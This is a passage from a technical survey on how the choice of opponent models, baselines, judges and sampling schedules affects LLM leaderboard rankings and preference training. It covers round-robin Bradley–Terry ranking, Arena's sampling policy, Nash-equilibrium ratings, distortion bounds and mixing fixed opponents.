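Xu and colleagues propose replacing the baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which every model plays every other on all the prompts. They then fit one Bradley–Terry score per model to the results, using the judge's probabilities instead of plain wins and losses. They tested the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's human ranking using Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. Spearman's correlation compares the models' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

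| Correlation with the human ranking | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Judges tend to favour long answers, so the length-controlled versions use a regression to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both responses had been equally long.

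With 20 models, the Kendall figures convert directly into the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking disagrees with the human ranking on 17 of 190 pairs, and the length-controlled round robin disagrees on 13. The two automated rankings differ on only four pairs, and the round robin agrees with the human order on all four. That is encouraging, but it would happen one time in 16 if each pair were a coin flip. For this set of models and this judge, correcting for length bias made a larger difference than replacing the baseline, cutting AlpacaEval's disagreements with the human ranking from 35 pairs to 17.

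A round robin also requires many more comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs, compared with 19 when every other model is compared with one baseline, and adding a twenty-first model means 20 more pairs. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of pairs with Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). A new model is first compared with a random opponent on all the prompts. The method then fits Bradley–Terry scores, picks the closest-scoring opponent the model hasn't yet faced, and repeats. With M models already on the leaderboard, the new model needs ⌈log₂ M⌉ opponents, or five when M is 20. Ranking 20 models from scratch this way takes 65 pairs.

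Xu and colleagues compared the rankings without length control, using 2,000 random trials for each number of models. Rankings from SWIM matched the human ranking about as well as those from the full round robin, and both matched it better than AlpacaEval's did. If the Bradley–Terry model is false, fitted scores also depend on which models were compared with each other, which the next section discusses.

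### Three baselines instead of one

WildBench has a cheaper design, in which the judge compares a model's response to each prompt with those of three baseline models. The model gets 1 point for a much better response, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, -0.5 for a slightly worse one and -1 for a much worse one. The leaderboard shows the average reward times 100, and a score of 0 means that the model is level with the baseline.

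Four models of similar overall quality finish in a different order against each baseline.

| Average reward | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −16.6 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | −18.3 | 24.1 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | −19.0 | 31.9 | 50.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −20.4 | 34.3 | 46.3 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks last of the four models when the baseline is GPT-4 Turbo and first when it is Claude 3 Haiku. If rewards on single prompts typically vary by about 0.7 around their average, the gap between two models has a standard error of about 3 points, so the order in the first column could be due to chance. Claude 3 Opus's lead of about 8 points over Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second column is harder to attribute to chance. The swing of 11.8 points between the two columns is about 2.7 standard errors, but these models stand out among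 dozens because their order changes, so chance is a more likely explanation than that figure implies.

Averaging over the three baselines still leaves the ranking dependent on the opponent. The average is the reward against an opponent that is each of the three models a third of the time, and different weights could change the order again. A model that earns a higher reward than a rival against all three baselines keeps its lead under any weights.

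Lin and colleagues compared the ranking from each version with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 14 models. The average of the three baselines had a Spearman correlation of 0.978, Claude 3 Haiku alone 0.982, and each of the other two alone 0.965. With 14 models, the gap between 0.965 and 0.982 is equivalent to four swaps of adjacent models. Haiku, the mid-strength baseline, did at least as well alone as all three together and needs a third of the judging.

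WildBench's judge also grades each response from 1 to 10 without an opponent, and that score reached 0.943. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found little difference between such grades and pairwise comparisons when the judge is a strong proprietary model. Pairwise comparison was clearly better for many smaller open judges.

### Newer judges

Xu and colleagues used two judges that are now old, and they left testing others to future work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues came closest to repeating the study. They used five judges from the DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, and ran the analysis again on AlpacaEval's prompts. Some of their 22 baselines still gave rankings much closer than others did to the ranking from all pairs, so the choice of baseline still mattered with newer judges. *ELSPR* (2025) instead removes non-transitive preferences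 from the data used to train judge models.

The choice of judge now seems to matter more than the choice among sensible baselines. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) kept the baseline fixed and changed the judge. On Arena-Hard, about 8 of 45 model pairs (18%) changed order when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Gemini as judge, and about 13 (29%) did when Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Gemini. By comparison, 4% of pairs changed order between AlpacaEval's baseline and a full round robin. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the Arena-Hard figures are sensitive to answers that a length limit cut off.

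Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found that rankings varied widely with the judge even without a baseline model. Five judges from three providers re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. Kendall's correlation with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge. At 0.17, about 15 of the 36 pairs of systems are in the opposite order from the human ranking, and at 0.89, about 2 are.

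In earlier checks, AlpacaEval's maintainers got the same ranking from three judges on part of their leaderboard, and Lin and colleagues also found that three judges gave very similar results. This may be because the models differed more in quality then, and models that differ widely keep their order under almost any judge.

### Tuning a model to the baseline

Developers can train a model to beat a fixed baseline. AlpacaEval's package includes the baseline's responses to all 805 prompts, so a developer could optimize a model against those exact responses. There is good evidence that developers benefited from the judge's biases, but little evidence that they tuned models to the baseline.

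AlpacaEval's judge tends to favor longer responses. When the benchmark's maintainers prompted the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own normal responses rose from 50% to 64%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 23%. Controlling for length reduced this effect to about a third of its size and tended to raise the rank of proprietary models, whose answers are often shorter. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes this change in rank as consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

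A version of Llama 3 8B trained with SimPO, a preference optimization method, had a suspiciously high length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 44.7% compared with 34.4% for Llama 3 70B, a model almost nine times its size. On WildBench it trailed the larger model against all three baselines, including a later version of the GPT-4 Turbo model that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. If the small model had learned to exploit GPT-4 Turbo in particular, it should have kept some of its lead against the later version. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt.

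A model tuned to beat GPT-4 Turbo should win against it more often than its results against other models predict. The Bradley–Terry scores from Xu and colleagues' round-robin tournament give a predicted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo for each of the other 19 models, which can be compared with the actual win rate from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o exceeds its prediction by the most, 3.0 points (51.3% against a predicted 48.3%), followed by Vicuna 13B at 2.4 points and Yi 34B at 2.2. None of these differences looks like the result of deliberate tuning. However, the comparison covers only widely used models, and a submission built to top the leaderboard might show a larger difference.

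## Ranking models against many opponents

Replacing the single baseline with a pool of models removes the dependence on any one opponent, but someone still decides which models to include and how often to compare each pair. These choices determine the opponent distribution.

### Fitting ratings to match results

Raw win rates are misleading when models face different opponents, because a model with an easy schedule wins more. Rating systems correct for this by estimating every player's strength at once. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the predicted probability that player i beats player j is 1/(1 + 10^(−(r_i − r_j)/400)). This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, where one unit of score equals about 174 Elo points. After each match, both ratings change:

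new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result),

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player rated 200 points above its opponent has a predicted win probability of 76%, so it gains 8 points for a win and drops 24 for a loss.

A leaderboard can instead fit all the ratings at once, choosing the ones that make the recorded results most probable. Chatbot Arena began with Elo and later switched to this method. As with a reward model, the best fit predicts the same number of wins for each model as it actually had, over the matches it played. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves the same for Elo when every pair counts equally.

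If every pair of models meets equally often, a model with a higher fitted Bradley–Terry score has more predicted wins, and so more actual wins. The fitted scores therefore rank models by total wins, even if the Bradley–Terry model is false.

### How the schedule changes the order

If we treat the solid (S), flashy (X) and weak (W) answers from the earlier example as three models, S beats X 60% of the time and W 80% of the time, and X beats W 95% of the time.

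| Matches S–X | Matches S–W | Matches X–W | S's wins | X's wins | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 140 of 200 | 135 of 200 | S ahead by 14 Elo points |
| 100 | 200 | 200 | 220 of 300 | 230 of 300 | X ahead by 24 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 of 300 | 175 of 300 | S ahead by 39 |

X takes the lead once each pair that includes W meets more than 4/3 times as often as S and X meet. Adding a second copy of W to the pool also puts X ahead, even if every pair meets equally often, because the fit weights opponents by how often they appear.

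If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the choice of which models play each other would affect only the precision of the scores, provided that the matches link the whole pool. This means that however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Otherwise, no finite set of scores fits the results best.

Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs, including two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, here called V and P, and a program called Zen. V beat P 70% of the time, P beat Zen every time, and Zen beat V 60% of the time. The ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these pairings, with P beating V 59% of the time and V beating Zen 58% of the time. Adding two numbers per program to represent cycles corrected all three predictions. But better predictions don't produce a ranking, because someone still has to decide how much each opponent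 counts.

### How Arena chooses pairs

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, has changed how it chooses pairs. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025, a public model's chance of appearing rose with its score and with the uncertainty about that score. By April 2026, Arena had made the chance "typically uniform", with extra matches for new and leading models. Both versions of the policy require at least 20% of matches to be between two public models, so up to 80% can include a model that its developer hasn't released.

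According to both versions, the scores also stay unbiased however the operators set these probabilities, because the fit reweights the matches. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the operators improved this step in July 2025 by weighting matches inversely to how often they appear. If that gives every pair equal weight, it turns the second row of the table back into the first and returns S to the top. The drawback is wider confidence intervals and more ties.

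Reweighting doesn't correct for which models are in the pool. A second copy of W would count as a separate model with its own pairs, so X would still lead. When the Bradley–Terry model is false, no set of scores is correct for every pair, so calling scores "unbiased" requires saying what they estimate. With equal weights, they estimate only how well a model does against an evenly weighted pool. Real pools contain closely related models. Of the 13 models that joined the text leaderboard in September 2026, three were versions of IBM's Granite 4.2 and three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-6. Retired models also affect the scores, because Arena counts their past matches even after it stops listing them.

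### The dispute over sampling rates

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million matches among 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of matches on its busiest day, compared with a peak of 3.3% for the startup Reka. These peaks come from about 5,800 matches scraped over three months, or roughly 65 a day, so a single day's figure is noisy, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to noise alone.

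LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the operators showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. This doesn't necessarily harm the ranking. In the third row of the table, extra matches between the two strongest models widened the lead of the one that wins their direct comparison. The operators also disputed the claim that open models received only 8.8% of matches, putting the figure at 40.9%. Much of that disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with downloadable weights, for a total of 38.6%.

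Their criticism of how models leave the pool is harder to answer. They found that the operators had cut the sampling rate of 205 models to nearly zero, while officially listing only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. Two simulations show how retirement could distort a ranking:

- In the first, four models played 2,000 matches while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D's record came almost entirely from the old prompts.
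- In the second, seven models followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. When every pair could meet, the fit recovered the true order. When each model met only some of the others, the fit misplaced four of the seven.

More matches would fix the second result as long as the pool stays connected, because it comes from sparse links between models and not from a wrong model of preferences. More data wouldn't remove the first result. Neither simulation used Arena's real records, so they don't show how much retirement has changed Arena's ranking.

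Singh and colleagues recommend a rule, first proposed by Arena's founders, that favours the pairs whose win rate estimates would gain the most precision from another vote. If two pairs have equally variable results but one has 10 votes and the other has 1,000, the rule picks the first more than 900 times as often. This would even out precision across pairs without changing what the ranking measures.

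### When users want different things

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (*Distortion of AI Alignment*, 2025) ask how useful the top-ranked model is to the average user. They assume each user gives each response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model with sharpness β. At β = 5, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons.

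If the two models in each match are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average user could, in the worst case, value some other model at least about β times as much as the top-ranked one. When β = 5, this worst-case ratio is at most about 6.4. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio can be unbounded if the draws are correlated, meaning that some pairings are more common than they would be under independent draws. They find this concerning because Arena oversamples new and leading models.

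One of their examples shows how a frequent opponent can reverse a ranking. At β = 5, suppose 97% of users value models a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 3% value only b, at 1. The average value of a is 0.194 and that of b is 0.03, and a beats b 71% of the time. Both nearly always lose to c, but b wins 3.6% of those matches and a only 3.2%, because the 3% who value b almost always pick it. If almost all matches are against c, the fit ranks b above a.

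This requires each of them to meet c about 109 times as often as they meet each other. The top place also remains correct, since c is the best model for the average user. The bounds therefore describe what could go wrong and don't estimate Arena's actual error. Weighting all pairs equally would prevent this particular reversal. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a different voting rule would rank real models better.

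### Weighting opponents by an equilibrium

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which weights opponents by an equilibrium policy instead of by how often they appear. It treats the match results as a game in which two players each pick a model, and rates every model by its average result against the equilibrium mixture. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Balduzzi and colleagues had rediscovered the maximal lottery from voting theory and extended it to other kinds of payoff.

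With S, X and W, the equilibrium always picks S, so each rating is a win rate against S, which gives 50% for S, 40% for X and 20% for W. Adding copies of W doesn't change the ratings. Neither does changing the schedule, which affects only how precisely each pair's win rate is known.

However, the ratings can fail to separate the top models. In the Go example, the equilibrium mixture of the three programs is 62.5% V, 25% Zen and 12.5% P. Each program wins half its matches against this mixture, so all three tie. The tie accurately describes a cycle, but it doesn't help a developer choose one of the programs.

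Small changes in the data can also change the ratings a lot. Suppose that S beats X only 51% of the time, the equilibrium always picks S, and W's rating is 20%. If a few votes lower that 51% to 49%, the equilibrium always picks X and W's rating falls to 5%, even though none of W's own results changed. Always picking S is still almost unbeatable after this change, since X wins only 51% of the time against it, but the ratings are very different. Balduzzi and colleagues list robustness to small changes among the properties a rating method should have.

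If S and X tie exactly, any mixture of them is an equilibrium. Nash averaging picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives the proof that this equilibrium is unique. An even split between S and X puts W's rating at 12.5%. If the pool also contains a copy of S, the most even split gives each of the three a third, and W's rating rises to 15%. So adding copies can change even an equilibrium rating when models tie exactly.

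Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to Atari games, with one player choosing the agent and the other choosing the game. In this setup, adding easy games can't inflate an agent's rating. Humans tied with the best agents of the time, and the researchers concluded that no agent had yet surpassed people.

### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Each comparison on a leaderboard like Arena involves two models and a prompt. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a game with three players. A "king" and a "rebel" each choose a model, and a third player chooses the prompt. The king earns between −1 and 1 depending on how strongly a judge prefers its model's response, and the rebel earns the opposite, except that it always gets −1 for choosing the king's model. The prompt player earns more when the two responses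 are further apart in quality. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the king's equilibrium strategy.

The researchers tested the equilibrium ranking on 17 models and the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. It was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving one or two places. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 added prompts, Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking. It stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500, because copies share the weight that a single prompt would have received. Gemini was judging its own responses, so the experiment shows that the method resists copies but not that Gemini was the best model.

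A simulation compared what each rating would encourage developers to build. When every new model had to maximize its Elo rating, successive models specialized in whichever skill the initial prompts tested most. Under equilibrium ratings, successive models improved at different skills.

However, the method needs results for every pair of models on every prompt. This experiment required 68,000 pairs of responses with eight verdicts each, or 544,000 verdicts. Comparing the models with a single baseline would have needed 64,000. Liu, Gemp and colleagues say that tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts are feasible on ordinary hardware, but that going further would be difficult.

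Games with three players can also have many equilibria that give different ratings, so the designers have to choose one. One version of their method gave each top model its own rank, while another, which lets the players coordinate their choices, tied three models for first. Choosing an equilibrium by ordinary entropy made the ratings sensitive to copies again, so they designed an entropy that treats similar options as one. The resulting ratings depend heavily on the few prompts that separate the strongest models, which makes them harder to explain to users than win rates.

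Ignoring copies is easier to justify for models than for prompts. The number of similar models in a pool doesn't reflect what users need, but thousands of people asking for the same kind of help is evidence of how they use the model. A developer could therefore weight opponents by an equilibrium and prompts by how often users send them.

The method in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) aims to reduce the amount of data required. It predicts payoffs from the available comparisons, so it doesn't need a verdict for every pair, and finds an equilibrium for each context. Its main measure of success is exploitability, averaged over test contexts. The synthetic experiments could use true payoffs to calculate this, but the tests on RouterBench and a driving task had to use approximate ones.

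## Choosing and mixing the comparison distribution for training

The mix of opponents affects which model ranks first on a leaderboard and, in training, which responses a policy learns to write. In the objective of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the opponent μ is the distribution that the responses in the preference data were sampled from, so anyone who collects such data also chooses an opponent. A developer can choose the opponent deliberately by deciding which models generate the responses that raters compare, or by preparing opponent responses for a judge to use during training. An opponent is fixed if the developer picks it before training and never updates it.

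### Four sources of fixed opponents

Suppose, as before, that raters prefer the solid answer S to the flashy answer X 60% of the time, S to the weak answer W 80% of the time, and X to W 95% of the time. The table gives hypothetical figures for four opponents. In every row the KL reference is the starting model and τ = 0.1.

| Opponent | Opponent writes S, X, W | S's win rate | X's win rate | Trained policy writes S, X, W |
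|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10%, 20%, 70% | 73% | 80.5% | 18%, 78%, 4% |
| Responses in a dataset | 20%, 30%, 50% | 68% | 70.5% | 27%, 69%, 4% |
| Human-written answers | 70%, 0%, 30% | 59% | 56.5% | 34%, 54%, 12% |
| Stronger model | 50%, 40%, 10% | 57% | 49.5% | 48%, 46%, 6% |

The starting model is the easiest opponent to obtain, because the developer already has it and can sample from it freely. The policy begins with a win rate of 50%, where the training signal is strongest, and the signal weakens as the win rate rises. Training against this opponent favours responses that beat the ones the starting model usually writes. In this example those usual responses are poor, so the trained policy mostly writes X, although raters prefer S.

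Using responses from an existing dataset requires no new collection, but the opponent is then a mix of the models that contributed, which are often older and weaker than the policy. If the dataset records which model wrote each response, a developer can change the mix by reweighting. In the second row, weighting comparisons with W by 0.4 and all others by 1.6 produces an opponent that writes W 20% of the time. S then leads X by 5 points instead of trailing by 2.5. Reweighting makes the estimates noisier, about as precise as unweighted estimates from 74% of the data. It also can't supply opponents that the dataset lacks.

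A stronger model takes more compute to run, and if it is far stronger, the policy loses nearly every comparison and learns slowly. The stronger model is the only opponent in the table that leads the policy to write S more often than X. The margin is small because the starting model wrote X twice as often as S, and the KL penalty preserves part of that difference.

Human-written answers usually cost the most, so a dataset tends to have one per prompt. The mixture in the third row describes these answers accurately only if the policy can't tell which prompts have weak ones. If it can, the response with the highest win rate depends on the prompt. Training favours S where the human wrote S, but where the human wrote W, the trained policy writes X 87% of the time. References of uneven quality can therefore teach a policy to write flashy answers on the prompts where the human writers did badly.

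### Upgrading the responses in a dataset

A stronger model can supply the responses that training is meant to imitate, as well as the opponent's responses. The KL reference must be able to produce the responses to be imitated, because otherwise their probability stays at zero however often they win. The opponent's responses don't have to meet this requirement, since they are only used for comparison. Kim and colleagues conclude that good data help DPO only where three sets overlap: the responses in the data, the responses the KL reference can produce, and high-quality responses.

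They tested a way of staying inside that overlap. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and trained three versions with DPO:

- The base version used the original UltraFeedback pairs.
- The second version used pairs whose preferred responses the researchers had replaced with the starting model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model.
- The third version continued from the second, with preferred responses picked from the second version's samples.

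The second version beat the base version 52.7% of the time, and the third beat the second 52.1% of the time. The third beat the base version 58.6% of the time, more than the 54.8% that the Bradley–Terry model predicts from the other two win rates. The difference could be noise, or the model may not fit these comparisons. The third version also had an extra round of training, so better data may not explain all of its lead.

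A simplified model in the same study suggests that such upgrades are most useful early in training. The policy in this model is a bell curve centered on a guess at the right answer, and responses closer to the right answer are better. Picking the best of K samples as one side of each pair increases the curvature of the loss when the guess is far off, which speeds up training. When the guess is close, the curvature is at most three quarters of what ordinary sampling gives.

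Kim and colleagues also found that a training step on many pairs from a fixed dataset can have an unintended effect, lowering the probability of many preferred responses. They attribute this to overlap in meaning, which their theorems don't account for because they treat responses as separate. In their explanation, a step that lowers the probability of a rejected response also lowers the probability of preferred responses that resemble it.

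### Scoring against several fixed anchors

A developer can use several opponent responses per prompt instead of one. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these responses anchors. A fixed reference policy writes them before training. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that compares two responses in writing and then names the better one. In the main experiments, the policy being trained samples eight responses to a prompt, and each response earns 0.1 for each of the eight anchors it beats. The reward is therefore 0.8 times an estimate of the response's win rate against the reference policy.

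The study compared this with two other opponents. The starting model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had a win rate of 27.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Opponent of each sampled response | AlpacaEval 2.0 after training | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy's greedy (most likely) response | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| The other seven samples | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Eight fixed anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |

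The method in the top row also scores responses differently, using the judge's probability of naming a response instead of counting wins, so only the other two rows isolate the choice of opponent. The full results for this starting model compare anchors with the policy's own samples in 40 settings, which combine five benchmarks, two judge sizes, policies with and without written reasoning, and one or eight votes per comparison. Anchors did better in 32 settings, worse in seven and equally well in one, and all but one of their leads were 2 points or less.

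That record is consistent, but the anchor method also used more comparisons. Comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing the eight responses with each other takes 28. Anchors reduce the number of comparisons only when each response faces fewer than half as many anchors as it would other responses.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of anchors. Eight or 16 were enough for most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Levelling off is expected, because more anchors from the same policy reduce the noise in the estimated win rate but don't change the win rate being estimated. Near 50%, the standard error is about 18 points with eight anchors, 12.5 with 16 and 3 with 256. The researchers suspect that large sets of anchors become repetitive, which would make extra anchors useless but doesn't obviously explain a decline.

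Their argument for where the anchors should come from is theoretical, since the experiments compare fixed anchors only with the policy's own samples, not with anchors from another fixed source. If the anchors come from the current policy, each update changes both the policy and its opponent. As the anchors improve, the same response earns a lower reward, so the training objective changes. Anchors from a fixed policy keep the reward for each response the same throughout training, as ordinary gradient methods assume.

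The argument is right that the target moves, but it is incomplete. A policy always wins half its comparisons with itself, so if an update accounted for the policy's change as both responder and opponent, the two effects would cancel exactly and the policy would learn nothing. Methods that use the policy's own samples avoid this by treating the opponent as fixed within each update.

A stationary reward also saturates as the policy improves. If the policy won 98% of its comparisons with the reference policy, and the comparisons were independent, about 85% of its responses would beat all eight anchors and earn the same reward. The runs in *RRC* probably stopped well short of that win rate. Under Bradley–Terry, a rise from 27.4% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval corresponds to beating the starting model only about 63% of the time.

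### What the sampling distribution can cost users

The table of four opponents assumes that raters' preferences are known. Gölz and colleagues ask how badly training can go when a developer knows only the comparisons. They use the model of users from the previous section, with values between 0 and 1 and sharpness β. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst case of

(highest average value that any allowed policy reaches) / (average value that the trained policy reaches).

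Allowed policies are those within a fixed KL divergence of the KL reference. The worst case is over all user populations, KL references and KL limits, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

No method can guarantee 1, because comparisons hide how much users care. Suppose β = 5 and 2.47% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Raters then split evenly on every pair, yet the average value of a is about 2.5 times that of any other response. If each user makes one comparison, the data look like coin flips and no method can single out a. With many responses, the best possible guarantee is

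R = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. R measures how far the logistic curve bends: it is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and β.

Equilibrium training achieves this guarantee. The proof rests on an inequality that holds for any two policies:

win rate of π against σ − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × (average value of π − average value of σ / R).

An equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average value. Substituting that policy for σ makes the left side at least zero, so the equilibrium policy's average value is at least 1/R of the maximum. This argument doesn't depend on the sampling distribution, which affects only how precisely we can estimate each preference probability from the data, provided that every pair has some chance of appearing. In the error bound, though,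 making the rarest response ten times rarer can require 100 times as many comparisons for the same precision.

A reward model ranks responses by their win rate against μ, so it compares the top-ranked response with the most valuable one only through μ. The proof loses one factor of R in relating the top-ranked response to μ and another in relating μ to the most valuable response. The resulting guarantee is R², or 6.4 at β = 5. It holds for every μ if the two responses in each pair are drawn independently and no KL limit applies.

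| Worst-case distortion at β = 5 | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium training | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reward model, independent pairs | between 3.5 and 6.4 | at least 6.5 |
| Reward model, correlated pairs | no bound | no bound |

Under these assumptions, DPO reaches the same policy as reward-model training, so the same results apply to it. Without a KL penalty, the method of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues picks the same response.

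### Oversampling one response to change the winner

The lower figure of 3.5 comes from a construction in which the developer samples one response, b, so often that the winner changes from a to c. A version with rounded numbers has three groups of users.

| Share of users | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Average | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.024 |

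At β = 5, raters prefer a to c 51.4% of the time, a to b 50.1% and c to b 50.5%. Response a is the Condorcet winner and has the highest average value. But c does slightly better than a against b, because the 91% of raters who hardly care about any answer still lean towards c. By the border formula from earlier, c overtakes a once b makes up more than about 76% of the sampled responses. If 90% of the sampled responses are b and 5% each are a and c, a reward model ranks c first, although c is worth about a third as much as a. Shrinking the two small groups of raters and the value of c together pushes the ratio of a's value to c's towards 3.5.

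These margins are so small that telling a and c apart by their win rates against b would take about 213,000 comparisons of each, so noise would often determine their order in a real dataset. The construction proves that the guarantee for reward models is worse than the one for equilibrium training, but it gives little evidence of how often real data cause such a reversal.

A KL limit makes larger losses possible. In the previous section's leaderboard example, frequent matches with c put b above a but left c in first place. If the three are responses, and the KL reference splits its output between a and b and almost never writes c, the limit rules out c. The trained policy then writes b, although a has about 6.5 times the average value. An equilibrium policy under the same limit would choose a, which beats b in a direct comparison.

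Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β. In their construction at β = 10, response a has 220 times the value of response b, while the equilibrium guarantee is a factor of 5. The reward model makes this mistake only if c appears in the data about 3,100 times as often as a or b and the KL reference almost never produces c. This mismatch between the data and the reference disappears when the KL reference also generates the data, as in the first row of the table of four opponents. It is an open question whether reward-model training has a good guarantee in that case.

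### Why correlated pairs remove the bound

Independent draws give every response the same opponent, μ. When pairs are correlated, each response has its own opponent, and the win rates no longer share a yardstick. The proof of unbounded distortion uses a chain of responses in which each one beats its predecessor but is worth less. With β = 5 and three equally large groups of users, the chain begins:

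| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average value | Wins against previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 | |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| a₃ | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| a₄ | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each step takes all the value from the group that liked the previous response most and gives each of the other two groups a little under half of it. Two of the three groups gain, so the new response wins a majority, but the total value falls. The average value approaches zero as the chain grows.

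If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, a Bradley–Terry model fits the data almost perfectly and gives each response a higher score than the one before. A policy trained on that reward therefore writes the last response, which is the least valuable. Comparing a₁ with a₄ would reveal the problem, since raters prefer a₁ 56% of the time, but the data hardly ever contain that pair, so the model still fits well. Equilibrium training uses the probability for each pair, however rarely the pair appears, so its guarantee still holds.

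Real datasets often have correlated pairs, such as a strong model's response with a weak model's, or the best of several samples with the worst. The R² guarantee doesn't cover either design, although a chain like this one would be unusual.

### Choosing the weights of a mixture

Mixing fixed opponents lets a developer combine their strengths. Because the win rate is linear in μ and appears in the exponent of the penalized optimum, the factor by which training favours one response over another is a weighted geometric mean of the factors each opponent would give alone. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, the opponent at 0 separated low scores better and the opponent at 3.5 separated high scores better. With τ = 0.1, an equal mixture favours a score of 4 over a score of 3 by a factor of about 3.9 and a score of 3 over a score of 0 by about 55, so it distinguishes responses reasonably well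 at both ends of the scale.

When Bradley–Terry fails, the weights can also decide the winner. A developer can set them as follows:

1. Pick a few candidate responses, or policies, that training might plausibly produce.
2. Have raters compare the candidates directly, and note which one beats the others.
3. Measure every candidate's win rate against each available opponent.
4. Choose weights for which the candidate from step 2 has the highest average win rate, by as wide a margin as possible.

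Step 4 is a small linear program because each candidate's lead over a rival is a weighted average of its leads over that rival when each opponent is used alone.

In the example with S, X and W, direct comparison favours S, and S has a higher win rate than X as long as the mixture writes W less than 40% of the time. Suppose the developer mixes the starting model, which writes W 70% of the time, with the stronger model, which writes it 10% of the time. If the starting model's weight is λ, the mixture writes W with probability 0.1 + 0.6λ, so S has the higher win rate when λ is below one half.

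The developer should stay well below that border for two reasons. First, the preference probabilities are estimates. With 1,000 comparisons between S and X, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, and if the true figure were 57%, the border would fall from 40% to 32%. Second, the KL penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, which writes X twice as often as S. Training at τ = 0.1 therefore makes S the more common answer only if its lead exceeds 0.1 × log 2, or about 7 points. W's share then has to be below about 12%, and λ below 4%. Lowering τ or choosing a different KL reference would relax that requirement without changing the opponent.

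This procedure relies on the candidates in step 1. A response missing from that list may have the highest win rate against the chosen mixture, and training will find it if the KL reference can produce it. Measuring again after training and adding the new response to the list catches some of these cases. The mixture can also include past versions of the policy, which a later section covers. If the direct comparisons in step 2 form a cycle, whichever candidate the weights favour will lose to some other candidate more than half the time.

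## Maximizing the worst-case win rate over a set of opponents

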